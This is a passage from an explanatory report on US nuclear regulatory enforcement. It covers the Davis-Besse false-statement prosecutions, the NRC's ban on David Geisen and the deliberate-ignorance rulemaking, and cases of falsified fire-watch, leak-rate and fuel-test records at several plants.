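5. It concerned something within a federal agency's jurisdiction.

The appeals court also required an intent to deceive. The statute separately forbids concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", and the first count against each defendant charged this kind of concealment. The government combined section 1001 with section 2 of the same title, which makes someone who willfully causes another person to commit a crime as guilty as if he had committed it himself. Section 2 matters when several people at a company write a document together, because the person who supplies a false figure is often not the one who sends it.

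Section 223 of the Atomic Energy Act makes it a crime to willfully violate many of the NRC's regulations and orders, usually punishable by up to two years in prison. It can cover conduct that involves no statement, such as running a reactor with a leak in violation of the rules. But where someone has lied to the agency, section 1001 carries a longer sentence and is far more familiar to judges. Prosecutors had charged Thermal Science under both statutes and dropped the section 223 counts before the verdict. They did not use section 223 against the Davis-Besse defendants.

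| | Accuracy rule (10 CFR 50.9) | Section 1001 | Section 223 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Information given to the NRC, and required records | False statements and concealment in any federal matter | Violations of NRC rules and orders, with or without a statement |
| State of mind | None | Knowing and willful, with intent to deceive | Willful |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not | Beyond a reasonable doubt | Beyond a reasonable doubt |

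The test for materiality is almost the same in a criminal court as under the accuracy rule. A statement only has to be capable of influencing the agency. Siemaszko objected that this let the jury convict him without finding that his statements had influenced the NRC. He also argued that the company had won its extension with a letter of 30 November that was not part of the charges. Gibbons rejected both arguments. The government did not have to prove actual influence, and in any case the NRC had cited all the earlier letters when it approved the extension.

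Siemaszko's second argument had some factual basis. The NRC had read most of the false statements by early November and was still refusing the extension. It agreed only after FirstEnergy offered an earlier shutdown and a full inspection, and it called those commitments "integral" to its decision. The letters were clearly capable of influencing the agency, but it is harder to say how much they affected its decision.

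### The company's penalties

On 21 April 2005 the NRC proposed to fine FirstEnergy $5.45 million, then the largest fine in its history. According to the NRC's *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations* (2005), $5 million was for restarting the plant in 2000 and running it without finding and stopping the leak. The remaining $450,000 was for several other violations, including the false information. Good Jobs First, which runs a database of corporate penalties, lists $110,000 for a severity level I failure to provide complete and accurate information. That is about 2% of the total, so the fine is weak evidence of how seriously the NRC took the false statements. Luis Reyes, the agency's senior manager, said the NRC would have shut the plant immediately if it had known of the leak.

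FirstEnergy agreed to pay the NRC's $5.45 million fine and said that this brought "regulatory closure", according to ENN's *FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Pays NRC Fine*. It had paid by January 2006, when it reached a separate $28 million settlement with the Justice Department. The Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006) confirms that the settlement was in addition to the fine, for a total of $33.45 million. The company could not pass either payment on to its customers.

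The settlement was a deferred prosecution agreement, under which the Justice Department would not prosecute FirstEnergy if the company kept to the terms, which ran to the end of 2006. FirstEnergy admitted the government could prove that its employees, "acting on its behalf", had knowingly made false representations to the NRC. It promised to cooperate against individuals and not to contradict an agreed statement of facts, which prosecutors could use as evidence if the company broke the agreement. Of the $28 million, $23.65 million went to the Treasury and $4.35 million to community projects such as wetland restoration and a park trail.

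The Justice Department explained in *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006) that the penalty reflected the revenue FirstEnergy had gained by misleading the NRC and delaying the inspection. The NRC instead sets a base amount according to the severity of the violation. A fine of $110,000 would hardly deter a company that stood to save millions by keeping a reactor running, but a penalty based on the gain at least removes the profit.

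### The trials

Goyal and three other employees also signed deferred prosecution agreements. The government offered Geisen one that would have required him to admit he had deliberately caused false representations, and he refused. In January 2006 a grand jury indicted Geisen, Siemaszko and Cook.

| | Role | Verdict | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Geisen | Engineering manager | Guilty on three of five counts, October 2007 | Three years' probation with four months' home confinement, a $7,500 fine and 200 hours of community service |
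| Rodney Cook | Contractor who coordinated the answers | Acquitted on all four counts, October 2007 | None |
| Andrew Siemaszko | Engineer for the reactor's cooling system | Guilty on three of five counts, August 2008 | Three years' probation and a $4,500 fine |

Siemaszko had faced up to five years in prison, according to Claims Journal's *Jury* (2008). Neither man went to prison, but the judge restricted both from nuclear work during their probation. In 2005, the NRC had already banned Siemaszko for five years over false plant records about the cleaning in 2000. It had also brought a separate case to ban Geisen.

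The government could easily prove that the statements were false, since the jurors could watch the videos. The two sides disputed what each man knew. Geisen admitted that the statements were false but said he had relied in good faith on people with first-hand knowledge. The government's evidence against him included Goyal's emails about the need to clean the head, the hold he had lifted in 2000 and a memorandum he had approved in June 2001, which acknowledged that deposits had impeded the last inspection. An NRC investigator also testified, from handwritten notes, that Geisen had admitted watching the videos in August 2001. Geisen denied watching them in full.

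Geisen's captions were the strongest evidence, because he had written them himself. In one, he assured the NRC that staff had "verified" that a pile of boric acid was not wet or active. He had told investigators that this information came from an engineer named Edward Chimahusky, who denied it. At trial he attributed it to a conversation with Siemaszko, who was recalling a conversation with somebody else.

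Siemaszko argued in his defence that other people had rewritten his drafts, which was partly true. His version of the footnote about 1996 had excluded four nozzles, and a compliance supervisor, Dale Miller, cut that exclusion. But the draft already claimed that staff had inspected all the nozzles, and Goyal testified that he had told Siemaszko otherwise. The jury also convicted Siemaszko over a letter of 1 November that he had no direct role in preparing, because its author had based a risk calculation on his table.

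The verdicts roughly match what each man wrote. The juries convicted Geisen over the letters of 30 October, including the one with his captions, and Siemaszko over the table and the risk calculation based on it. Cook had mostly assembled other people's material. He had also removed the 90% claim and added a caveat that staff had inspected only the accessible part of the head. These changes may have helped him, but juries do not give reasons.

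### Deliberate ignorance

Both men appealed to the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, which upheld both sets of convictions on 15 July 2010. Siemaszko's appeal depended on the sufficiency of the evidence and on materiality. Only Geisen's appeal raised the issue of deliberate ignorance, which is whether a jury can treat someone as knowing a fact because he chose not to find it out.

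The trial judge had told the jurors they could convict Geisen on this basis only if they were sure he was "aware of a high probability" that the submissions were false or concealed material facts. He warned that carelessness, negligence or foolishness was not enough. Geisen objected that the jury might have convicted him for negligence anyway, because so much of the evidence showed poor checking. He also thought it illogical for the government to claim both that he knew the truth and that he had avoided learning it.

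The court approved the instruction because it stated the law correctly and included the warning. It then held that any mistake in giving it would have been harmless, because the evidence was sufficient to show actual knowledge and courts presume that jurors do not convict on a theory the evidence does not support. It also found enough evidence of deliberate ignorance. Geisen had vouched for the inspections on a slide before Siemaszko had finished reviewing the videos. He could not recall asking Siemaszko in person about the claim that staff had seen 65 nozzles in 1996. He had also written the captions from memory without consulting anyone.

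Taken alone, these failures look much like negligence, since busy managers often fail to check things. They look more suspicious because Goyal had repeatedly warned Geisen about the deposits and the difficulty of inspecting the head. The court mentioned those warnings, but it also wrote that Geisen "put little effort into informing himself", which would equally describe a manager who was merely careless. The court only had to decide whether a reasonable jury could have convicted him, resolving every conflict in the testimony in the government's favour. The trial judge, who had heard the witnesses, called it "a close case".

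Judge Gilbert Merritt dissented on another point. Four government witnesses had told the jury about their dealings with prosecutors, but the trial judge had not let Geisen testify that he had refused a deal. Merritt thought evidence of the refusal might have persuaded a juror that Geisen believed he was innocent, and would have ordered a new trial. The majority replied that people refuse such deals for other reasons, including the effect of an admission on their careers.

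Geisen asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling on deliberate ignorance, and the Justice Department opposed the request in its *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2010). Under the ruling, a criminal jury in the Sixth Circuit may treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The NRC's deliberate misconduct rule refers only to what a person "knows", even though it carries lighter consequences.

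### Siemaszko's whistleblower claim

FirstEnergy fired Siemaszko and Goyal in September 2002 for giving the NRC misleading information. Siemaszko claimed the company had really punished him for raising safety concerns, and filed a complaint under section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, which protects nuclear workers from retaliation. He had some evidence that he had raised such concerns. He had put the hold on the reactor head in 2000, and according to one of Goyal's emails, he was asking in August 2001 for three large openings so that staff could see and clean the head.

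The complaint helped the prosecution. Eric Calhoun, the federal investigator who handled it, asked Siemaszko whether he had given the NRC inaccurate or misleading information. Calhoun testified that Siemaszko said he had. According to Calhoun, Siemaszko also said that the company had seen him as a hero, that he had received a $1,000 bonus, and that others had played a greater role. The trial judge called the testimony of Calhoun and Goyal particularly "damning". The government's investigators dismissed the complaint, according to the Justice Department's *Former FENOC Employee Convicted for Concealing Information from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2008), but Siemaszko pursued it before the Labor Department's judges.

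His conviction became an obstacle there. Section 211(g) removes the law's protection from an employee who deliberately causes a violation "without direction from his or her employer". The employer has to prove that the employee caused a violation, did so deliberately, and acted without direction. An administrative judge dismissed Siemaszko's case on this ground. The Department of Labor's Administrative Review Board reversed the dismissal on 29 February 2012, according to the department's *Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest* (2012). The board held that the conviction settled the first two points but not the third, and sent the case back for a hearing.

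The board saw ample evidence that the company might have directed him. Prosecutors had obtained convictions or agreements from several of his colleagues, including his supervisor, and his superiors had edited the letters, evidently to keep the plant open. Direction could be implied, and pressure might count as direction. FirstEnergy's earlier admission that its employees had acted on its behalf probably weakened its position, though acting for a company is not quite the same as acting on its orders.

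Employees had lost other cases on this point. At an Exelon plant, managers forcefully told an employee named Hibler to inspect some welds, and he falsely certified that he had. He lost his protection because nobody had told him to falsify the records. In an earlier case, operators at Florida Power ran two unauthorised tests on a reactor to gather data about a safety problem they thought the company was neglecting. The NRC acknowledged that they had exposed errors, but the board denied them protection because they could have raised the matter with senior managers or the NRC.

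In the Florida case the board also decided that an employee acts "deliberately" under section 211(g) if he recklessly disregards whether he will cause a violation. This standard is broader than the NRC's deliberate misconduct rule, which requires actual knowledge. A reckless worker could therefore lose his protection against retaliation even though the NRC could not punish him under that rule.

One member of the board in Siemaszko's case thought that section 211(g) was too harsh if read literally, because even a minor technical violation could defeat a whistleblower's whole claim. The member proposed that deliberate misconduct should instead reduce the damages an employee can recover. The same member doubted that Siemaszko's conviction settled anything, because the jury had returned a general verdict. Two of the three counts on which it convicted him listed several false statements, and the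 verdict did not show which of them the jurors had found to be lies.

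## The ban on David Geisen: how an order against a person is tested

On 4 January 2006, the NRC barred David Geisen from nuclear work for five years, shortly before a grand jury indicted him. A jury convicted him in October 2007. In August 2009, the NRC's own judges ruled in his favour over the same events, even though the agency's staff only had to show that their charge was more likely true than not.

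### What a barring order does

The NRC issues bans on individuals under 10 CFR 2.202, the regulation it uses for all enforcement orders. The eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders* requires an order to state the alleged violations and the person's right to a hearing. The person normally has 20 days to answer in writing and under oath, and must admit or deny each charge. Anyone who consents to an order gives up the right to a hearing and to any later challenge in court.

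The regulation sets no length for a ban. The NRC's *David Geisen; Order Prohibiting Involvement in NRC-Licensed Activities (Effective Immediately)* (2006) barred Geisen for five years from any activity that needs an NRC licence. If he already had such a job, he had to leave it at once and give his employer a copy of the order. If he took a nuclear job in the five years after the ban, he had to notify the NRC within 20 days of accepting the first one and explain why the agency should trust him to follow its rules. The NRC's enforcement director could relax any of these terms for good cause.

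An order ordinarily takes effect only after the person has had a chance to contest it. The NRC can make an order effective immediately if public health, safety or interest requires this, or if the violation was willful. Since every deliberate violation is willful, the staff can seek immediate effect whenever they charge someone with deliberate misconduct. The Commission acknowledged in 1992 that people might lose their jobs while they waited for a hearing, but it gave priority to safety. It also provided for quick decisions, generally within 15 days, on whether a ban should stay in force in the meantime, according to the NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015).

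That early challenge is hard to win. The staff need only "adequate evidence", which a licensing board described in 2005 as reliable, probative and substantial, but less than a preponderance. The person cannot use subpoenas or demand documents, and the board cannot suspend the ban while it considers the motion. If the board upholds the ban's immediate effect, its ruling is final. If it rules for the person, the ban stays in force until the Commission decides what to do.

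Geisen's case involved the second and third of these tests:

| Question | Who decides | What the government must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Should the ban apply before a hearing? | Licensing board | Adequate evidence of a violation, and of willfulness or a need for immediate action |
| Should the ban stand? | Licensing board, then the Commission on appeal | More likely than not, the person committed the violation |
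| Is the person guilty of a crime? | Jury | Guilt beyond a reasonable doubt |

### The case against Geisen

The Office of Investigations (OI) began its inquiry at Davis-Besse in April 2002 and finished its report in August 2003. The staff issued the ban in January 2006, more than two years after the report and over four years after the letters to the NRC. Nothing seems to have become urgent by then, although the regulation does not require urgency if the conduct was willful.

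An NRC enforcement panel had proposed a five-year ban because the events were significant and the agency had already imposed one on another former Davis-Besse employee for equally serious misconduct. That employee was evidently Andrew Siemaszko, whom the NRC had barred in 2005.

The staff charged Geisen with approving FirstEnergy's three written answers to the bulletin when he knew they were incomplete and inaccurate. They also charged him with helping to prepare and present false information for calls and meetings that autumn. To show that he knew, they relied on documents he had signed or received, conversations with colleagues and two interviews he gave after workers found the cavity.

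Some of this evidence showed only that he had been warned. He reviewed a consultant's September 2001 report that described deep deposits left at the top of the reactor head after the 2000 shutdown. A senior adviser who had watched some of the video told him that the deposits would rule out the kind of examination an industry research body was then developing.

The interviews were closer to admissions. In March 2002 Geisen told a consultant that he had learned from reviewing the videos in August 2001 that the head was not completely clean. In June he told company interviewers that Davis-Besse had taken credit for a general inspection that clearly did not meet the bulletin's requirements. The June remark may reflect what he understood by then, after the cavity had changed how people saw the earlier inspections. The March remark is stronger evidence because it places his knowledge before the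 letters. But a manager can know that some deposits remained without knowing that a table of inspected nozzles is wrong.

One document from the case contrasts Geisen's position with that of his employer, FirstEnergy. The company was responsible for failures in cleaning, inspection and disclosure at its plant, whoever committed them, but Geisen was liable only if he himself knew the truth and intended to lie about it. Inferring his guilt from the plant's failures would risk treating negligence as intentional wrongdoing.

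### A hearing delayed until after the verdict

Geisen asked for a hearing on 23 February 2006, according to the NRC's notice of the board's creation. He never challenged the order's immediate effect, so the ban continued while he waited.

The staff wanted to postpone the hearing until the criminal case was over. They had made the same request in Siemaszko's case, where a divided board agreed. The Commission upheld that delay in May 2006, in a *Memorandum and Order* (2006) on his appeal. Geisen's board refused to wait, and the Commission upheld that decision too, in another *Memorandum and Order* (2006). Even so, the NRC's *Notice of Evidentiary Hearing* (2008) for Geisen is dated 21 November 2008, more than a year after the jury's verdict.

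By then the staff had a conviction to rely on. Under the doctrine of collateral estoppel, a person convicted of a crime cannot later dispute any fact that the conviction depended on, either in a civil case or in an NRC enforcement hearing. If the jury had necessarily found that Geisen knew the statements were false, the board could have accepted that finding without deciding the question again.

A majority of the three-member board declined to do so. The board considered the evidence for itself and ruled on 28 August 2009 that the staff had not proved deliberate misconduct. By then the ban had been in effect for almost three years and eight months.

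The staff asked the Commission to suspend and review the board's decision. The Commission affirmed the decision on 27 August 2010 (NRC, *Commission Orders for 2010*), just over four months before the original ban would have expired. The criminal court had also restricted Geisen from nuclear work during his probation, so his victory at the NRC did not by itself let him return to the industry.

Geisen then applied to recover his legal fees. According to the NRC's account, the objections to his claim were that he had not documented his costs and that the staff's case had been "substantially justified", which would bar recovery. In reply he submitted his lawyers' invoices and an indemnification agreement (a contract under which one party covers another's losses) with FirstEnergy. A technician or small contractor without such an agreement might find it cheaper to accept a ban than to fight one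 for four years.

### How the jury and the board could disagree

The NRC's *Deliberate Misconduct Rule and Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness* (2014) calls the result an "anomaly". The government had met the harder standard of proof in court but not the easier one before the board, though the jury and the board had answered different questions.

The jurors could convict Geisen for either actual knowledge or deliberate ignorance, and they returned a general verdict without specifying which they had found. The NRC's rule on deliberate misconduct covered only actual knowledge, and the agency's staff conceded that the jury instruction on deliberate ignorance did not meet that standard. The Commission called the difference between the two standards "highly significant, indeed, decisive".

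A simplified example shows why the outcomes need not conflict. Suppose someone weighing the evidence thinks there is a 40% chance that a manager knew a letter was false and almost a 60% chance that he deliberately avoided finding out. On a jury that may treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, she should vote to convict, because she has no reasonable doubt that one or the other is true. On an NRC board, she should rule for the manager, because it is more likely than not that he did not actually know.

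Nobody knows whether the jurors reasoned this way. They may all have been sure that Geisen was lying, in which case the board disagreed with them about the facts. The federal appeals court ruled that the evidence was sufficient to show actual knowledge, but that did not establish what this jury had believed. A special verdict, in which jurors state their findings on particular questions, could have done so. If the jurors had found actual knowledge, the board could have applied collateral estoppel.

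When the Commission dropped careless disregard from the rule in 1991, it predicted that the misconduct the rule still covered would "not differ significantly" from what prosecutors might charge as a crime. The Commission overlooked deliberate ignorance, which most federal appeals courts now treat as a form of knowledge.

### The proposal to cover deliberate ignorance

In September 2010, a week after its decision, the Commission asked its lawyers to review how NRC cases and criminal prosecutions affect each other, when to use immediately effective orders in such cases, and how much a person must know to be liable. In 2012 it told them to draft a rule covering deliberate ignorance, and it published the proposal on 11 February 2014.

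The lawyers had surveyed federal court decisions for a definition. They relied mainly on *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, a 2011 case in which the Supreme Court said that a person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The proposal applied this test to both halves of the rule. A person would have broken paragraph (a)(2) by submitting information he thought was probably wrong, if he had taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming that it was. The definition of deliberate misconduct would have covered a person who took similar steps to avoid learning that his actions would cause a violation.

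Courts disagreed about whether someone who intentionally avoids knowing a fact acts "knowingly", and the federal appeals court in Washington doubted it in 2006. The Supreme Court recognised the disagreement but considered it reasonable to infer knowledge from deliberate ignorance, provided that courts did not confuse deliberate ignorance with recklessness or negligence.

The proposal would have let a board rely on a conviction like Geisen's even if the jury had not said which kind of knowledge it found. It might have helped the staff less when they had to prove a case themselves, because the proposal required a deliberate action. A manager who suspects that a video is damning and tells his staff not to send it to him has taken such an action, but one who has the same suspicion and never gets round to watching it may not have. Much of the evidence of Geisen's deliberate ignorance was of the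 second kind. He hadn't asked certain questions, and he had vouched for the inspections before a colleague finished reviewing the videos.

The NRC dropped this part of the proposal in October 2015. It agreed with commenters that the standard was subjective and therefore difficult to apply, and concluded that the benefits would not outweigh the extra complexity and burden. The objection has some merit, because the staff would have had to prove both what a person suspected and why he did not check. But the NRC already has to prove actual knowledge, which is also a fact about someone's mind. The rule stayed as it was when the board cleared Geisen, and still had its 1998 wording in June 2026.

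### Who has to prove what at the start

The NRC adopted the rest of the proposal, which took effect on 19 November 2015. It clarified who must prove what when someone challenges a ban's immediate effect. Judge Michael Farrar, who chaired Geisen's board, had pointed out in a separate opinion that the old wording seemed to place the burden of proof on the accused person. Someone who had just lost his job would apparently have had 20 days, unless the NRC granted more time, to show that the order rested on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error".

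Under the amended text, the person must still come forward with evidence against the order, but the staff must persuade the board that adequate evidence supports it. The board may also hear live witnesses and allow cross-examination if that would help it decide. Live testimony matters in a dispute over what someone knew, because a judge may learn more from watching a witness answer questions than from reading an affidavit. The NRC said it was only confirming existing practice.

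In 2020, Joseph Shea, a vice-president of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, filed a motion challenging an immediately effective ban. The board hearing his case granted the motion because the staff had not presented adequate evidence of an intentional violation, according to *Nuclear Employer Alert*, a law firm's newsletter. The case then went to the Commission, which issued its own decision in 2021.

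An order can take immediate effect if a violation was willful, which includes careless disregard. But the Shea board reasoned that if the order accuses someone of breaking the deliberate misconduct rule, the staff also need adequate evidence that the person acted knowingly. The board called this "not an onerous burden", and the staff still failed to meet it. Geisen might have raised the same issue in 2006 instead of waiting three and a half years for a ruling, although the interviews and documents in his case might well have been adequate evidence.

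### Other bans and the public list

The NRC names the people it sanctions on a public web page, *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Individuals*. It normally removes a notice of violation after a year but keeps a ban on the page until the ban ends. It also posts letters and plea agreements in which other bodies, such as the Justice Department, have restricted someone's nuclear work. A prospective employer can therefore find out about a ban even if the person's last employer refuses to discuss it, a possibility that worried the Commission in 1990.

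The NRC's list includes the case of Brandon Neff, a contract supervisor at the Columbia Generating Station, whom the NRC barred for three years in November 2012. He had tried to cheat a random drug test in June 2011 and then signed a form attesting that nobody had adulterated the specimen. He gave the false information to the plant's operator rather than to the NRC, but the rule covers both. The false statement was material because NRC regulations require the tests. Knowledge is much easier to prove in a case like this than in Geisen's. Neff could hardly claim that he believed the form after trying to cheat the test, whereas Geisen was vouching for inspections that other people had carried out.

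In December 2024 the NRC barred David Huey, a manager at Titan Inspection, for three years because he had deliberately directed a radiographer to work without the second qualified person that the regulations require. Titan did industrial radiography, which uses a radioactive source to look for flaws inside metal. The NRC had cited the company that September, without a fine, for a separate violation of the radiography rules. Huey's ban is the most recent in the agency's published figures for 2024 and most of 2025, and it did not involve a false statement.

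### How often the NRC bans people

The NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for 2024 counts 14 escalated actions against individuals, and Huey's was the only ban. The NRC's *2025 Individual Actions*, last updated on 16 September 2025, has ten entries, none of them a ban.

| Action against an individual | 2024 | 2025, to 16 September |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 1 | 0 |
| Notice of violation, severity level III | 5 | 9 |
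| Notice of violation, severity level IV | 8 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 10 |

There were no bans in 2025, although five of the year's ten notices were for deliberate misconduct. One went to a former reactor operator at Arkansas Nuclear One who had visited non-work websites hundreds of times while on watch. Another went to Hartford Hospital's former radiation safety officer, who had deliberately put inaccurate survey results in a report on a contamination spill. Neff had also supplied false information about a safety matter, but he received a three-year ban.

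The NRC has not explained why it issued so few bans. Both men had already left the jobs in which they broke the rule, which may have made a ban seem less necessary, though a ban would have stopped them from taking similar jobs elsewhere. The difficulty of proving intent probably matters too. In 2024 OI substantiated willfulness in nine investigations and did not in 41. The agency's defeats in the Geisen and Shea cases may have made its staff more cautious, but there is no direct evidence of this.

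These figures also do not show that bans have become rarer. They cover less than two years, and in 1990 the Commission expected to use its new power over unlicensed people in fewer than five cases a year. The public page is a poor basis for comparing bans with notices of violation over a longer period, because a five-year ban stays on it about five times as long as a notice.

The staff now act faster after an investigation than they did against Geisen. In 2024 they took an average of 229 days to finish the ten enforcement cases that came from OI. The count starts when they receive OI's report or, if later, when they learn the Justice Department has declined to prosecute. None of the NRC's enforcement actions that year led to a hearing, so no board tested the evidence behind them.

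## Falsified leak tests, fire watches and inspection rounds

A fire watch is a person who walks through part of a plant on a schedule, often every hour, while a fire barrier, alarm or sprinkler there is out of service. The NRC requires such tours to prevent fire from damaging vital equipment, and requires plants to keep logs certifying that staff completed each tour.

The log is often the only proof that someone did a fire watch or inspection round, because nobody can check afterwards whether a person walked through a room at a given time, whereas an engineer who doubts a pump test can run the pump again. The people who fill in the log usually work alone, many of them at night.

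### Leak rates at Three Mile Island

One case predates both of the NRC's rules. On 28 March 1979 the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had the worst accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power. Two months later Harold Hartman, a former control-room operator, told NRC investigators that staff had falsified the reactor's leak-rate tests for months before the accident. These tests estimate how much cooling water is escaping from the reactor system. If the leak is too large, operators must fix it or shut the reactor down.

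Hartman said he had reported the problem to his supervisors, who told him to fudge his reports "to get a good leak rate", according to the ABA Journal article *Feb. 29, 1984*. He testified that staff ran the test "day and night" and only occasionally got an acceptable reading. If they filed the good readings and discarded the rest, the record would have been false even if every number in it came from a real test.

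The NRC began investigating Hartman's allegations on 22 March 1980, ten months after he made them. The Justice Department later asked the NRC to postpone further inquiry until the criminal case ended, according to an NRC summary. In November 1983 a grand jury indicted the plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison. The company faced 11 charges over false leak data from October 1978 to the day of the accident, according to *Three Mile Island Falsified Reactor Coolant Leak Rates*, an account by the local citizens' group Three Mile Island Alert.

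On 29 February 1984 Metropolitan Edison pleaded guilty to one count and no contest to six others, accepting conviction on those six without admitting guilt. Three weeks later the Commission told the Office of Investigations (OI) not to reinvestigate what the prosecution had resolved, though OI could still look into individual operators.

The NRC's own conduct also came under suspicion. Three Mile Island Alert reports that the agency had said it could find no evidence of a crime. A press report in the group's *TMI Alert Island Update 1985* (1985) says the Justice Department told Congress in 1985 that it was investigating whether an NRC official had lied about the agency's inquiry. That was an investigation, not a finding, but Hartman's allegation clearly took a long time to have any effect.

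In 1983 an NRC appeal board ordered that the hearing on restarting the site's undamaged first reactor be reopened to consider Hartman's allegations. The NRC's staff also examined whether workers had falsified leak tests there and whether managers had been involved.

### Checking logs against door records

In April 1992 the NRC's *Information Notice No. 92-30* warned reactor licensees that mechanics, technicians and operators might have falsified logs at several plants. It also reminded staff of the penalties. The notice required no action from licensees, but many compared their logs with the computer records of their security doors.

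The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reported that about 30 sites had at least one log entry that did not match the door records. The mismatches involved operators who toured the equipment, as well as contract fire watches and radiation technicians. Some licensees also noticed operators finishing certain rounds suspiciously fast, according to an NRC letter to the industry.

One mismatch is weak evidence of dishonesty, because a card reader can fail or a worker can follow a colleague through an open door. But the reviews showed that plants already had a second record of where people went, kept for a different purpose and outside the control of whoever filled in the log.

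### San Onofre: five and a half years of fire-watch logs

Southern California Edison had such records at its San Onofre plant, but for years nobody used them to check the fire watches. The NRC's *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2007), a report by OI, describes a contract fire watch who had worked at the site for about 20 years. Two people covered each midnight shift. Every hour they walked separate routes, which took about 15 minutes, and every two hours they swapped routes.

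Until spring 2001, the plant's procedure required fire watches to scan a bar code in each area, and the contractor's supervisors observed the rounds. The plant then dropped the scanner and had its own fire department supervise the rounds. The woman lost her post as a shift supervisor and became an ordinary fire watch. About a month later she stopped making most of her rounds. She kept signing the hourly sheets, but nobody reviewed them; a supervisor told OI, "We stopped checking it, basically."

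That supervisor caught her on 28 December 2006, about two weeks after taking over his role. He came in early and waited in the room where the 7 a.m. round should have ended, but no one arrived. He then checked the security records. She had entered the plant's protected area at 11:44 p.m. and left at 7:54 a.m., and had not entered any other controlled area in between. Yet she had signed for rounds every hour from 12:13 to 7:16 a.m. He asked her for an explanation, and she said she had none.

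The company then compared her logs with the gate records for roughly one shift a month. From April 2001 to December 2003, she had completed her rounds on 11 of the 33 dates sampled. Over the next three years, her logs didn't match the gate records in 32 of the 36 months. OI counted 55 failures. Almost all of these came from the sampled shifts, so the true number was probably many times higher. The same checks on the other fire watches found nothing wrong.

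One colleague, who joined in February 2006, had come close to finding out. After about three months, he noticed that she was sometimes still in the office when he came back from a 40-minute round. He began checking which way her clipboard and hard hat were facing, and if they had moved, he assumed that she had been out. A letter to the company, also titled *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2007), describes her moving them as part of the cover-up.

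OI readily concluded that the fire watch had acted deliberately, because she had the training, had taught new fire watches how to do the job, and had done it correctly on some of the sampled dates. A federal prosecutor declined the case. The contractor dismissed her, and Southern California Edison recorded the dismissal in a personnel database that nuclear plants use to control access.

The NRC judged that the missed rounds had very low safety significance. The plant had other layers of fire protection, and because of the route swaps, someone else made a round within two hours. The agency still considered escalated enforcement because the violation seemed willful and managers had not supervised the midnight shift.

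The case went to mediation in December 2007 and ended the next month in a confirmatory order, NRC's *In the Matter of Southern California Edison Company* (2008). The NRC agreed not to issue a fine or a notice of violation. The NRC had substantiated several other willful violations at San Onofre in the previous year, and the company worried that the plant might have a safety culture problem. Among other things, the company had to commission an outside assessment of that culture, extend its ethics programme to long-term managers and supervisors of contract workers, and periodically sample repetitive rounds and logs.

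Critics told the Los Angeles Times (2008) that a large fine would have been more appropriate. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, pointed out that supervisors had missed the fabrications for five and a half years, and he thought this reflected badly on the NRC's inspections too. His criticism was reasonable. The risk from the missed rounds was small partly by luck, since a second dishonest fire watch on the same shift would have removed the two-hour limit.

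### Waterford: seven fire watches and a supervisor

That happened on a larger scale at Waterford, a Louisiana plant run by Entergy. Between July 2013 and April 2014, seven contract fire watches initialled log entries for tours they knew they had not made. According to the NRC's order, *In the Matter of All Power Reactor Licensees* (2016), an Entergy supervisor received information about the suspected wrongdoing and willfully failed to act on it. A contractor's manager also gave incomplete and inaccurate information about whether one fire watch was trustworthy enough to enter the plant unescorted.

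The false entries continued into April 2014, although OI had opened its investigation on 3 February. OI took until May 2015 to finish.

An Entergy spokeswoman said the company had found and reported the initial problem, according to the Herald-Guide's *Entergy not penalized for falsified inspections*. The NRC did not explain in its order how the problem was discovered. The newspaper also reports that one worker had admitted to sleeping through an inspection recorded as done. Entergy said the contractors involved no longer worked for it and that it had stopped using their firm for fire watches.

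Entergy settled through mediation and, like Southern California Edison, received neither a fine nor a notice of violation. It had already started observing fire watches at least twice a month, comparing their logs with keycard or door-alarm records, and using an electronic tour system alongside the paper log. The order also required it to have an industrial psychologist, or someone similarly qualified, look for common causes in five years of integrity cases across all its nuclear plants, and to brief every fire watch on why the job mattered to nuclear safety. A fire watch who goes months without seeing a fire could easily come to see the tour as a formality.

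The Waterford order, issued in April 2016, also covered Entergy's other plants, including Grand Gulf in Mississippi. According to a later NRC order, three operators at Grand Gulf skipped parts of their rounds and made false log entries between February and December 2016. This does not prove that the Waterford measures failed, because Entergy had months to carry out many of them. But by April, Entergy had already trained its nuclear staff across the company on the accuracy and deliberate misconduct rules, and had asked each plant to check itself for the weaknesses found at Waterford. The Grand Gulf case also ended without a notice of violation or a fine.

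### Indian Point: the chemistry manager's fuel tests

Daniel Wilson, the chemistry manager at Entergy's Indian Point plant near New York City, falsified test results for the emergency generators' diesel fuel. His department sampled the fuel about every three months and measured the fine particles in it. If the level in the reserve tank exceeded the limit, the plant had 30 days to correct it. If it failed to do so, it had to declare all the generators inoperable and shut down both reactors.

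Samples from the reserve tank exceeded the limit in June and December 2011, and so did a November sample from another tank. Nobody wrote the internal report that would have alerted the plant's operators. Early in 2012 an Entergy team preparing for an NRC inspection noticed that the report was missing, and on 2 February it asked Wilson's department about it. Over the next four days Wilson entered three passing results for repeat samples that nobody had taken, and backdated them to 2011 (NRC's *In the Matter of Daniel Wilson* (2014)). Later that month he wrote a report with a false explanation for the missing paperwork, and he resigned in April.

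Wilson admitted the fabrication to OI. He said he believed the original results were wrong, because staff had drawn the fuel from the bottom of the tank, where sediment collects, and shipped it in tin-coated cans that could contaminate it. Newer industry guidance advised against both practices. He wanted time to prove his theory and did not want the plant to shut down unnecessarily.

He may have been right about the samples. The NRC (2014) later found that the generators would still have worked, because the limit was conservative and filters cleaned the fuel. But he could have reported the results and argued that they were unreliable. Instead he invented better ones, which kept the plant's operators and the NRC from making a decision about two reactors. The NRC objected specifically to his deciding for himself whether a limit was valid.

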